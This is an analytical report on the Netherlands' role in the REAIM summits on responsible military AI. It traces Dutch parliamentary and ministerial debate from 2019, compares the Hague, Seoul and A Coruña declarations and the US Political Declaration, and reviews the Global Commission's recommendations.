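# The Dutch Foreign Ministry and the REAIM Process on Military AI

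## Why the Dutch government took up military AI

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use AI. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence held the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Later summits were held in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. About 2,000 people attended the summit in The Hague, including delegations from 80 governments, and companies, universities and campaign groups ran most of the smaller sessions. Governments can endorse the summits' declarations, but an endorsement creates no legal duty.

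In April 2019 the Dutch parliament asked the government to press for binding rules on new weapons of mass destruction. The government did not initially plan to hold a summit of this kind, but over the next four years ministers turned the request into a broad international conversation about AI. Their letters to parliament show each step.

### The terms of the debate

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, from predicting when a truck will break down to finding targets in drone footage. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* limited the first summit's programme to military operations, meaning the use of force and the steps and decisions that lead to it. This still included intelligence, surveillance, data analysis and command systems as well as weapons.

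Autonomous weapon systems are a much narrower category than military AI. They are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer falls outside that definition, although it may strongly influence who is killed. The Dutch government also distinguishes autonomous weapons from "fully autonomous" ones, which would choose their own military objective and the time and place of attack. It rejects fully autonomous weapons outright because it believes people could have no meaningful control over them.

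International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to limit civilian harm. These duties apply whatever the technology, so a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to review whether it can use the weapon lawfully.

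Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, a political declaration records what governments say they intend. A government that ignores a declaration risks embarrassment but breaks no law, so governments can agree on declarations more quickly.

### From a treaty to a summit

Sven Koopmans, a member of parliament for the liberal VVD, put forward his motion on 24 April 2019 with seven co-signatories from seven other parties. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) stated that new technology was producing weapons that were cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale, so that they could count as weapons of mass destruction. They added that the existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover these weapons. They called on the government to act with like-minded countries, "practically and realistically", as a driving force for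 a treaty or other binding international rules, as widely supported and far-reaching as possible. The rules were to control the production, deployment, spread and use of the new weapons, but the motion did not mention AI.

Foreign Minister Stef Blok, of the same party as Koopmans, did not want such a treaty. He had set out his general view on 13 May in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2019), a letter that parliament had requested before the motion. He argued that general rules written with possible future weapons in mind could hold back useful civilian technology, and that existing law was enough as long as people kept meaningful control over weapons. He preferred agreements on separate fields.

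Blok addressed the motion in his next letter, the *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019) of 20 September. He wrote that existing law sufficed for the time being and that new technologies were too diverse for one general treaty. He then listed what Dutch diplomats were already doing on AI, autonomous weapons, drones and cyber operations, and presented this work as the follow-up to the motion. He also promised an international conference, which at that point was to be about standards for the commercial drone industry.

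Five days later, Blok also disputed the motion's premise. In his written answers in *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2019), he said the government was reluctant to class new technologies as weapons of mass destruction, a label normally kept for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms. He thought autonomy could even reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more precise.

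The government made its fullest case against a treaty that November, after members of the centrist party D66 asked why states could ban chemical weapons but not autonomous ones. It replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019), that autonomy covers a wide range of techniques, many with civilian uses and many developed by private companies. It argued that a treaty would need such general wording that it would add little to existing law, and might suggest that existing law fell short. Any further agreement would also need the commitment of the United States, China and Russia.

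This is a decent argument about autonomous weapons, but Koopmans had also asked for controls on production and spread, and humanitarian law mostly governs use. On spread, the government could cite the Arms Trade Treaty, as well as the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime, two groups of exporting states that coordinate their national controls without a treaty.

Blok repeated his position almost word for word in the *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020) of 28 October. He also announced a meeting of legal experts with the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, to check this position by looking for gaps in existing law. The experts' main conclusion was that existing law applied in full and was sufficient for now, but that states might later have to reinterpret it.

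Blok reported that result in March 2021, in the same set of answers that brought the government the closest it ever came to the motion. Koopmans had meanwhile amended the 2021 budget, and the ministry had freed up extra capacity for the subject. In the answers (Koopmans and Blok, 2021, *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*), the minister acknowledged that new measures might be necessary and named production bans, like those on nuclear and chemical weapons, among the possibilities. He planned a conference for that year to launch an arms control initiative on one or more technologies, such as drone swarms and robotics, covering design, production, export and use. He also raised the idea of a trial text of international regulation.

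By October 2021, Ben Knapen, by then foreign minister, had changed that plan, moving the conference to late 2022 and making AI its only subject. According to the *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) of 11 October, he chose AI because many regard it as one of the most disruptive technologies, it has many military uses, and the Netherlands knows a lot about it. He wanted countries to take a concrete step towards agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing law. He also wanted to protect the Dutch technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies. He planned to invite states well beyond the usual like-minded group because broader support would make any agreement more effective.

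Choosing AI narrowed the list of technologies but widened the subject, since most military uses of AI involve no weapon. Russia's invasion of Ukraine widened it further. The next letter, the Ministeries van Buitenlandse Zaken en Defensie's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) of 8 July, was the first in the series signed by the defence minister, and it opened with the need for armed forces that could defend the country. The programme now explicitly included decision support and data analysis. Its goal was now a joint international agenda, which the ministries were already discussing with 17 countries. They ruled out any decision on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which an expert group of states discusses such weapons.

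In the *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 26 January, three weeks before the summit, the two ministers hoped for a closing declaration, followed by a dialogue on the importance of international agreements. This fell far short of a treaty, partly because of the war and partly because of the wish to include the great powers. But the government had also doubted the case for a treaty from the start, and it never proposed a draft in these four years of letters.

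### How the ministry closed the file

Officials treated the REAIM summit as fulfilling the Koopmans motion before the summit had produced anything. In a memo of 12 January 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2023) told the minister that the cabinet was giving substance to the motion by organising REAIM. After the summit, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), a memo of 21 April whose title refers to "completing" the motion, formally closed it.

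The officials pointed to three results: more than 50 countries had backed the summit's Call to Action, an independent Global Commission would advise on regulation, and South Korea would hold the next summit. They described the Call to Action as a first step towards international agreements within existing law.

They also explained that REAIM was not an alternative forum for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons because its subject was broader than the mandate of the CCW expert group, and included decision support, data analysis and cyber defence. But a forum with a broad subject could still take up a narrow one. The government had given a stronger reason in its answers of November 2019, when it called the CCW the only suitable platform because all the relevant states belonged to it. A rival forum might have given reluctant states an excuse to neglect the CCW talks. However, the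 CCW decides by consensus, so one determined state can hold up the rest.

The memo's last point was that binding agreements on autonomous weapons or other military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. The ministers' letter to parliament of 23 June, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), repeated the point about forums but left this one out. It did stress that both the United States and China had joined the Call to Action, and that effective regulation would need a broad dialogue first.

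This fits parliament's request better than it may seem at first. Koopmans and his colleagues asked the government to make an effort, and no government can promise a treaty that others must sign. They wanted that effort to be practical and realistic, and the rules to have the widest possible support. A ministry that starts by gathering support can claim to follow that part of the text.

REAIM fits the rest of the motion poorly. Parliament asked for binding rules, but REAIM's texts are not binding. Parliament also asked for controls on production, deployment and spread, and on weapons with the potential for mass killing, while the summit dealt with responsible use of a general technology. It is also unclear how many countries are "enough". The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came into force without the United States, Russia or China, and in 2019 the government itself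 cited both weapons as examples of what treaties forbid. Those treaties have obvious limits, but few people would call them senseless. And if binding rules require broad support first, a summit that gathers support is preparation for the task in the motion. The ministry's own phrase, a first step, is hard to reconcile with the word "completing".

### Two hosts and two emphases

Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra opened the summit with three sentences that ChatGPT had written for him. In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, Hoekstra (2023) argued that states had banned expanding bullets and chemical and biological weapons, and had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear arms, only after those weapons had done their damage. He said that with AI they could act before the damage was done, as their predecessors had tried to do at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and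 1907.

The speech was good for the setting, but its premise was weak. He told delegates that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not been unleashed on the battlefield", yet his ministry had written in 2019 that Dutch forces already used AI in mine-hunting underwater drones and the Patriot air defence system. His precedents were also all binding agreements, which this summit was not going to produce.

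A day later, Hoekstra framed the issue differently. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023), he said that the delegates had learned how their work differed from traditional arms control, and that AI was "much more about risk management". Arms control limits what states may own or do, while risk management assumes that they will have the technology and aims to ensure they handle it with care. In the statement that the Government of the Netherlands published after the summit, he still promised that the country would remain "a driving force" for international agreements, the role Koopmans had asked for in 2019.

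Defence Minister Kajsa Ollongren, quoted alongside Hoekstra, started from military needs. She said AI was crucial to the forces of the future and would simplify operations and logistics, allow faster and better-informed decisions, protect Dutch troops, and limit harm and casualties, given "the right frameworks and legislation". Her position was compatible with Hoekstra's, but she treated international rules as a condition for using AI acceptably, while he treated them as the purpose of the exercise. Her claim about casualties needs more support than she gave it, because faster decisions spare civilians only if the data behind them are right, and they leave less time to check those data.

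### What the armed forces have to do

By then Dutch forces already had a set of principles to follow. In its 2021 AI strategy NATO committed its members to apply six principles to every AI application they develop or consider for deployment, at each stage of its life:

- **Lawfulness:** the application complies with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people use judgment and care, and it is clear which human answers for the result.
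- **Explainability and traceability:** the people concerned can understand the system and reconstruct how it reached its output.
- **Reliability:** the system has a defined purpose, and the forces test it for that purpose.
- **Governability:** operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias.

These six principles are political commitments among allies. In its revised strategy, NATO kept all six and called it vital to use new AI, such as systems that generate text and images, "as soon as possible". NATO also applies the principles to autonomous systems.

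The Dutch defence ministry set out its own AI plans in June 2023 in the *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*. The strategy covers unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, business operations, and safety. Most of it is about making better use of data. The ministry wants to combine sensor data from F-35 fighters, Reaper drones and other equipment to get a picture of the battlefield more quickly, and to service vehicles according to predicted wear instead of a fixed calendar. The strategy acknowledges that nobody had settled who owned which data, that the ministry lacked suitable computing facilities, and that specialists were scarce.

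The strategy also requires staff to document how an algorithm works, which choices its makers made and how people use it, and the ministry is to develop standards that auditors can test it against. People remain responsible for setting a system's goals and the legal and ethical limits within which it operates. This rule is deliberately looser than requiring human approval of each shot. The planners expect defensive systems such as the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles, to become more important because modern weapons increasingly outpace human reactions.

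The covering letter, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023), reported that an algorithm policy existed and that the ministers were setting up oversight of it with the data protection officer and the security authority. The ministers had recent reason to be careful, because that January a commission had reported on the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, an army unit that experimented with data gathering, and had stressed that such experiments must obey the law.

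REAIM played only a modest part in this. Officials updated the plan after the summit, but in an internal memo on the *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* they advised the minister that the strategy overlapped somewhat in content with the follow-up to REAIM but had no connection with it. The Dutch state was asking other countries to write national strategies for military AI while handling its own separately.

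Later policy has moved towards faster adoption. In its digital strategy, the Ministerie van Defensie (2025) presented smart algorithms and autonomous systems as a source of striking power and called for responsible and effective use of AI. In 2026 members of parliament questioned the ministry's reliance on Palantir, an American maker of data analysis software, for decision support. The ministry answered that the software was crucial and gave the forces a clear advantage over potential opponents, but that they would use it only until a European system was ready. Its safeguards include limiting Palantir's network access to screened staff of Dutch nationality and keeping all data in a Dutch-controlled private cloud. These measures deal with secrecy and dependence on a foreign supplier. They do not address whether an officer can understand and question the software's advice, which is the concern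 of NATO's third principle.

### Export licences and online freedom

The foreign ministry can also influence AI through export controls, which, unlike REAIM, are legally binding. Since September 2023, ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, has needed a Dutch licence to sell certain deep-ultraviolet models outside the European Union. The government extended the requirement to two older models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

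The Freedom Online Coalition resembles REAIM more closely. Governments founded it in The Hague in 2011 to defend human rights on the internet. Its members have issued joint statements on AI and human rights, which also carry only political weight.

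## The three summits and what their declarations ask

Since 2023 the REAIM declarations have become more specific, while fewer governments have endorsed them.

| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15–16 February 2023 | 9–10 September 2024 | 4–5 February 2026 |
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom | Spain |
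| Attendance | about 2,000 people, 80 government delegations | more than 2,000 people from over 90 countries | 85 states |
| Declaration | Call to Action, 25 points | Blueprint for Action, 20 points | Pathways to Action, 28 paragraphs |
| Endorsing states | 57 | about 60 | 35 on the day, 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | endorsed | endorsed | did not endorse |
| China | endorsed | did not endorse | did not endorse |

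Published counts of endorsing countries for 2023 range from "more than 50" to "more than 60". The Dutch government keeps an official list, which Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, sums up as nearly 60. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published a month after the event, gives an exact figure of 57, as does the European Leadership Network. Some of the variation comes from rounding, since Dutch ministers told parliament "nearly 60" in April 2023 and "more than 50" in June. The higher figure dates from the closing day, when Courthouse News reported that twenty of the attending nations had not signed, which would leave 60 of the 80 delegations.

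The two founding countries swapped roles at the Seoul summit, with South Korea as host and the Netherlands as one of four co-hosts, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026). This spread sponsorship across three continents, though the Netherlands and South Korea remained co-chairs of the process.

The organisers planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, but it slipped to February 2026. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the process lost some momentum because of the delay. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks after the summit, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. Support therefore fell by about a quarter, less than the first reports implied. Of the 45 endorsers,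 22 are European Union members. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong

If targeting software marks a building as an ammunition store, an officer approves a strike, and the building turns out to be full of families, who is accountable for the decision?

Under point 6 of REAIM's Call to Action, the endorsing states will "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The Call does not specify which humans, so the responsible person could be the officer using the system, her commander, the programmer or the official who bought the software. Point 12 adds safeguards and human oversight, and acknowledges that people have limited time and capacity. Those limits matter because an officer with thirty seconds to check a recommendation oversees it only in name, but the Call offers no remedy beyond research and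 training.

Under point 9(c) of REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", so nobody can simply blame the program. The same point calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It also says that staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. If the officer had no way of finding out why the software chose that building, someone gave her an inadequate tool, but the Blueprint does not settle who.

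Paragraph 10 of REAIM's Pathways to Action makes both states and individuals accountable, for omissions as well as actions. A commander who skipped a check, or a ministry that fielded a program without testing it, could therefore be at fault even though neither picked the target. Under paragraph 12, decision-support software should not replace human judgement, and the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, including training and fatigue. Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command, so that an individual is responsible for each operation. It also suggests digital forensics and after-action reviews.

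With those records, investigators could establish who saw what and when, but they would still have no rule for dividing the blame between the officer who trusted the recommendation and the people who tested or approved the system. Paragraph 10 also leaves out the company that built it. Criminal law does not easily settle the question, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer who believed a wrong recommendation in good faith may not have committed one.

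### From principles to procedures

The change is clearest in what the texts say about testing. In 2023 testing appeared only in a warning that adopting AI prematurely, without enough testing, might cause harm. In Seoul, governments committed to further discussions about measures including test protocols. The Pathways call on states to write testing into doctrine and procurement, to certify systems where appropriate, and to limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Under this rule, an army that had tested a program only on tank columns in open country should not use it to identify vehicles in a city.

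The Call did not cover recording how a system reached its output. The Blueprint recommended continuing work on traceability. Under the Pathways, states should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents.

The 2023 Call did not mention legal reviews, and the Blueprint encouraged them. The 2026 Pathways use the more direct wording "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already required this of states that had joined the protocol, so the provision adds most for states that have not. The Pathways also encourage each state to appoint a national contact, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whereas the Call only invited states to write strategies.

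But all of these recommendations follow the phrase "we invite all stakeholders", so even "conduct legal reviews" is an invitation. Nobody checks whether a state has taken it up. States may share their policies with one another, but only voluntarily and where national security allows.

In the Seoul Blueprint, governments called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The later Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and all of them voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained. This reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had endorsed the Blueprint with that sentence in it, and the United Kingdom had co-hosted the summit that produced it.

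The 2026 text also omits the Blueprint's phrase about human control over the use of force. It therefore has more on who answers for a strike that goes wrong than on who must be in control beforehand.

Paragraph 11 of the Pathways introduced two new topics, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. The first usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and the second would surpass them. Under the paragraph, states should anticipate that AI may advance faster than "assurance methods", the tests and other evidence that a system is fit to use. The paragraph sets no limit and no point at which a military should refuse to deploy such a system. The rule on tested uses is also awkward to apply to a general system, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

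### The American declaration

On the last day of the summit in The Hague, the United States published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The European Leadership Network believes this probably surprised the hosts. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary for arms control, told the delegates that the summit had inspired the declaration.

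The first version had 12 guidelines. The revised version of November 2023 has ten measures, which Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reprint with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop it. The main commitments are these:

- States take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully.
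- Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons.
- Each system has a well-defined use, and the military tests it for that use throughout its life.
- Users have enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking.
- Defence staff can audit how developers built a system and which data they used. The commentary makes clear that outsiders need not have this access.
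- Forces have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The revision dropped a guideline on human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The Seoul Blueprint included almost the same wording ten months later.

Neither the Declaration nor the Call to Action is legally binding. A state that endorses the Declaration undertakes to apply the measures in its own forces and to publish appropriate information about how it does so. Endorsers of the Call mostly promise to keep talking, learn more and involve companies, universities and campaign groups. This made the Call easier to join, and China joined it but not the Declaration.

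Thirty-two states had endorsed the revised Declaration by 1 November 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that, within weeks, 45 countries, including the Netherlands, had joined the United States. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump of the endorsing states' first meeting. At that meeting, the states planned three working groups, which Harjani lists as assurance, accountability and oversight.

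The work stopped after the change of administration in January 2025. Harjani describes a pause in all efforts, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a suspension. The commitments formally remain, but the United States no longer leads any work on them.

### Who stayed out

Russia has never taken part. The Dutch organisers did not invite it in 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to Just Security, Russian diplomats at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia was unlikely to praise an event that excluded it, but its exclusion weakens any claim that REAIM represents the world.

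China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, although some press reports indicate otherwise. For example, a Reuters story on the third summit, published by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), omits China from the endorsers at both earlier summits. But Reuters had reported China's signature at the time, in a story the South China Morning Post published as *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, and Dutch ministers told parliament the same.

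China's later absence is most likely due to its preference for the UN. It recommended working through the UN in 2023, voted for the 2025 UN resolution on military AI and supported a new UN process in Geneva in June 2026. China also seems to care about the issue, since its representatives in Seoul privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, according to the Carnegie Council (2024). Even so, a military with advanced AI has reasons to be wary of rules, whether states write them at the UN or elsewhere.

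The American absence in 2026 is harder to explain. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, and RSIS also cites fears that Washington might annex Greenland. These tensions explain the reluctance of other governments better than that of the United States. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Yet the Pathways' measures on legal reviews, defined uses and testing closely resemble those Washington urged on other states in 2023.

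The wording was therefore probably not the main obstacle. The Trump administration objects to international rule-making on AI more generally. It voted against the 2025 UN resolution, argued that a UN role in deciding AI's future violates national sovereignty, and skipped the Geneva talks. It has not rejected REAIM in the same way, and it sent a delegation to A Coruña. But Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul.

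Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to be limited while their adversaries are not. This is a weaker explanation for refusing the Pathways than for resisting arms control, because the Pathways ban nothing and testing a system before relying on it also protects the army that uses it.

The two powers still discuss military AI with each other. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both countries had accepted much the same idea in The Hague, but this agreement was reported as one official's account of a conversation, which gives other governments little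 to hold them to.

India, Brazil and South Africa attended the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, without endorsing its text. Austria, which wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, did not endorse it either, but did endorse the Pathways in 2026. Ukraine, which had not attended the first summit, also endorsed the Pathways.

### The critics and the government's reply

Campaigners and academics objected in 2023 that the Call to Action did not bind anyone or limit any weapon. Some also told reporters that it ignored weapons that kill without human intervention, AI-guided drones, and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The criticism about escalation was a little unfair, because the Call lists it among the world's concerns, though it offers no specific measure against it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, called the commitments weak and lacking in political vision.

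In ECNL's *Open letter* (2023), published a week after the summit, nine organisations asked the government for a moratorium on developing military AI until it had clear policies and a robust system for managing the technology's effects on human rights. The organisations, which included the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argued that military AI would do disproportionate harm to marginalised communities. They also wanted the Netherlands to support international laws and narrower military and national security exemptions in the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and asked the government to consult the people affected.

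Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, accepted the project but criticised its execution, arguing that the Call set no trackable goals and treated every use of AI alike, although rules for killer robots should differ from rules for supply software. Teeratanabodee also wrote that companies and campaign groups had no part in the drafting. In their letter of 23 June 2023, published by the Tweede Kamer, the ministers describe the Call as reflecting conversations with business, academics and civil society. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government can consult people without involving them in the drafting.

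The government had already answered the main criticism in parliament. Four days after the summit, the D66 MP Hammelburg asked why the ministers had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons and strongly regulate military AI. The two ministers replied on 11 April that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023). They wanted to put the subject on the international agenda and improve understanding of it, and so contribute to stronger regulation in time.

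They said the Call was compatible with their wish to ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law and to regulate the rest. But they saw little support for negotiating such rules outside the CCW, and again doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would work. They also called weapons with autonomous functions indispensable to a well-equipped force, a position that was hard to reconcile with a moratorium.

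The 2023 declaration was vague, but the United States and China both endorsed it. Neither endorsed the 2026 declaration, which still does not limit any weapon.

### A fourth summit in Nairobi

After A Coruña it was unclear whether there would be another summit. On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the meeting would focus on turning commitments into practical action.

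Harjani advises Kenya not to make another declaration the main goal. He suggests working groups that write guidelines on specific issues, an idea borrowed from the stalled American process. He also suggests a permanent platform for talks with companies. REAIM will also have to show what it adds to the UN, where states will hold their own dialogues on military AI in 2027 and 2028, as SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) notes.

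## The expert commission, the regional consultations and the UN resolutions

The Dutch foreign ministry wanted governments to keep working on military AI between REAIM summits, which were more than a year apart. It set up a commission of experts, consulted governments region by region, and took the subject to the UN General Assembly. South Korea was its partner in most of this.

### The Global Commission

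The ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first summit in February 2023. The Commission was to help soldiers, lawyers, engineers and diplomats understand one another's work on military AI, and to write recommendations for governments, armed forces and companies. It had no power to negotiate. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran the secretariat with three of its staff, at the ministry's request and expense. The Commission had an initial term of two years and closed in September 2025, when it published its report.

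The expert commission started slowly. Byung-se Yun, South Korea's foreign minister from 2013 to 2017, became chair only in early 2024, and the members held their first meeting in Washington that July, 17 months after the commission's launch. They later met in East Asia, Stellenbosch, Abu Dhabi and The Hague.

Yun had 17 fellow commissioners, whose views differed widely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had both argued for banning autonomous weapons, while Michael Horowitz had worked on Pentagon policy on such weapons. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, was also a member. Another 31 experts wrote policy notes and commented on drafts, but only Yun and the commissioners were responsible for the final text, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025).

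### The model from cyberspace

In 2017 the Dutch government had backed another temporary group of independent experts, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, whose secretariat also included HCSS, alongside the EastWest Institute. In 2019 that commission proposed eight norms for behaviour online. The best known was that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, the basic systems that everyone depends on, such as those that route traffic and match website names to addresses.

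That norm was fairly successful. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave the EU cybersecurity agency a role in protecting the public core. In 2021 a UN working group open to all states agreed on a report that covered infrastructure essential to the "general availability or integrity of the Internet", which is close to the commission's wording. The norm is still voluntary, and the other seven are much less well known.

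For military AI, the ministry copied the cyberspace commission's independent membership, short duration and secretariat. The cyberspace commissioners had written norms of a sentence or two, which a diplomat could paste into a UN draft. The AI commissioners instead wrote about 60 pages of guidance in several layers, which is more useful to an official drafting a national policy but harder for governments to adopt together.

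### How independent was it?

The ministry founded the Commission, paid for its secretariat and commented on its drafts, and the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a foreword to the report. Ministries from South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Kenya also commented, so every government that has hosted or is about to host a REAIM summit had a chance to influence the text. The report's list of commenters also includes the International Committee of the Red Cross and a researcher from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, but no American, Chinese or Russian government body.

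HCSS has reasons to stay on good terms with the government, since it regularly does research for the foreign and defence ministries. So does Clingendael, an institute in The Hague that also trains diplomats. The Asser Institute, which had helped the government look for gaps in existing law, was somewhat freer. Its project on law and ethics in military AI, DILEMA, received money from the Dutch Research Council. The groups overlap, though, and in April 2024 Tim Sweijs, the Commission's scientific adviser, gave a DILEMA lecture on norms for military AI. The Commission does not include Asser or Clingendael among the organisations it thanks for supporting its meetings.

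The commissioners departed from Dutch policy. They called for a binding commitment on nuclear weapons, and their options for states included a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details for later. The Dutch government had doubted the value of treaties in this field since 2019.

The commission was much gentler with REAIM itself. It praised the first two summits and proposed a yearly REAIM meeting as the start of a permanent dialogue, but did not examine whether any government had changed its practice because of a declaration, an obvious question for an independent body. The ministry probably had most influence through the task it set, which was to work out how armed forces can use AI responsibly. Whether they should use it for certain purposes at all was secondary.

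### Which uses worry the commissioners most

The commissioners first had to decide which military uses of AI deserve attention, and this is one of the better parts of the report. They rated each use by four criteria:

- how far it differs from civilian uses
- how much harm a failure would do
- how much the system depends on machine learning, which is less predictable than rules written by hand
- how easily a fault could spread to other systems

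Four areas ranked highest: command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, and cyber and information operations. Logistics ranked lower because armies move supplies much as companies do. Military medicine also ranked lower because it resembles civilian medicine, although mistakes there can kill. These lower rankings are reasonable where civilian safeguards also apply to armed forces, but often they don't. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

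The commissioners' main worry about AI in war is automation bias, which can lead an officer to approve a system's recommendations without questioning them. GC REAIM accepts that AI could in theory help commanders estimate civilian harm before a strike, but finds repeated failures in practice, including software that misclassified civilians.

Between states, the main danger is that AI will shorten the time for decisions. A government may then misread an exercise as an attack, or fear that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it fires first. The commissioners also think AI could give leaders more time to think by analysing warning data faster. They do not say which effect is more likely, and it may depend on whether leaders use the extra time themselves or give it to another automated step.

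They also discuss the spread of weapons. Armed groups as well as states already build cheap guided drones from commercial parts, and openly available AI models are hard to keep from anyone. AI could also help inspectors verify arms control agreements. Another concern is the dependence of poorer states on richer ones, and of governments on the companies that own the data, models and computing power.

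The commissioners insist that nobody should describe risks on the basis of what systems could "potentially do". This rule is sensible as a guard against hype but poor for arms control, because people can be killed before the evidence is available. It also conflicts with Hoekstra's argument for acting before the damage is done. The commissioners do not fully follow the rule themselves, since they discuss artificial general intelligence and the possible loss of human control over it, though they call such scenarios speculative.

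### Three principles

The report's central idea is "responsibility by design". Developers and armed forces should deal with legal and ethical problems from the first plans for a system until its retirement, instead of leaving them to whoever ends up using it. The three guiding principles spell this out:

1. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles.
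2. Developers must follow a structured process of design and testing that protects human responsibility, so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators".
3. Institutions must give the people involved the training, and the understandable systems, that they need to make informed decisions.

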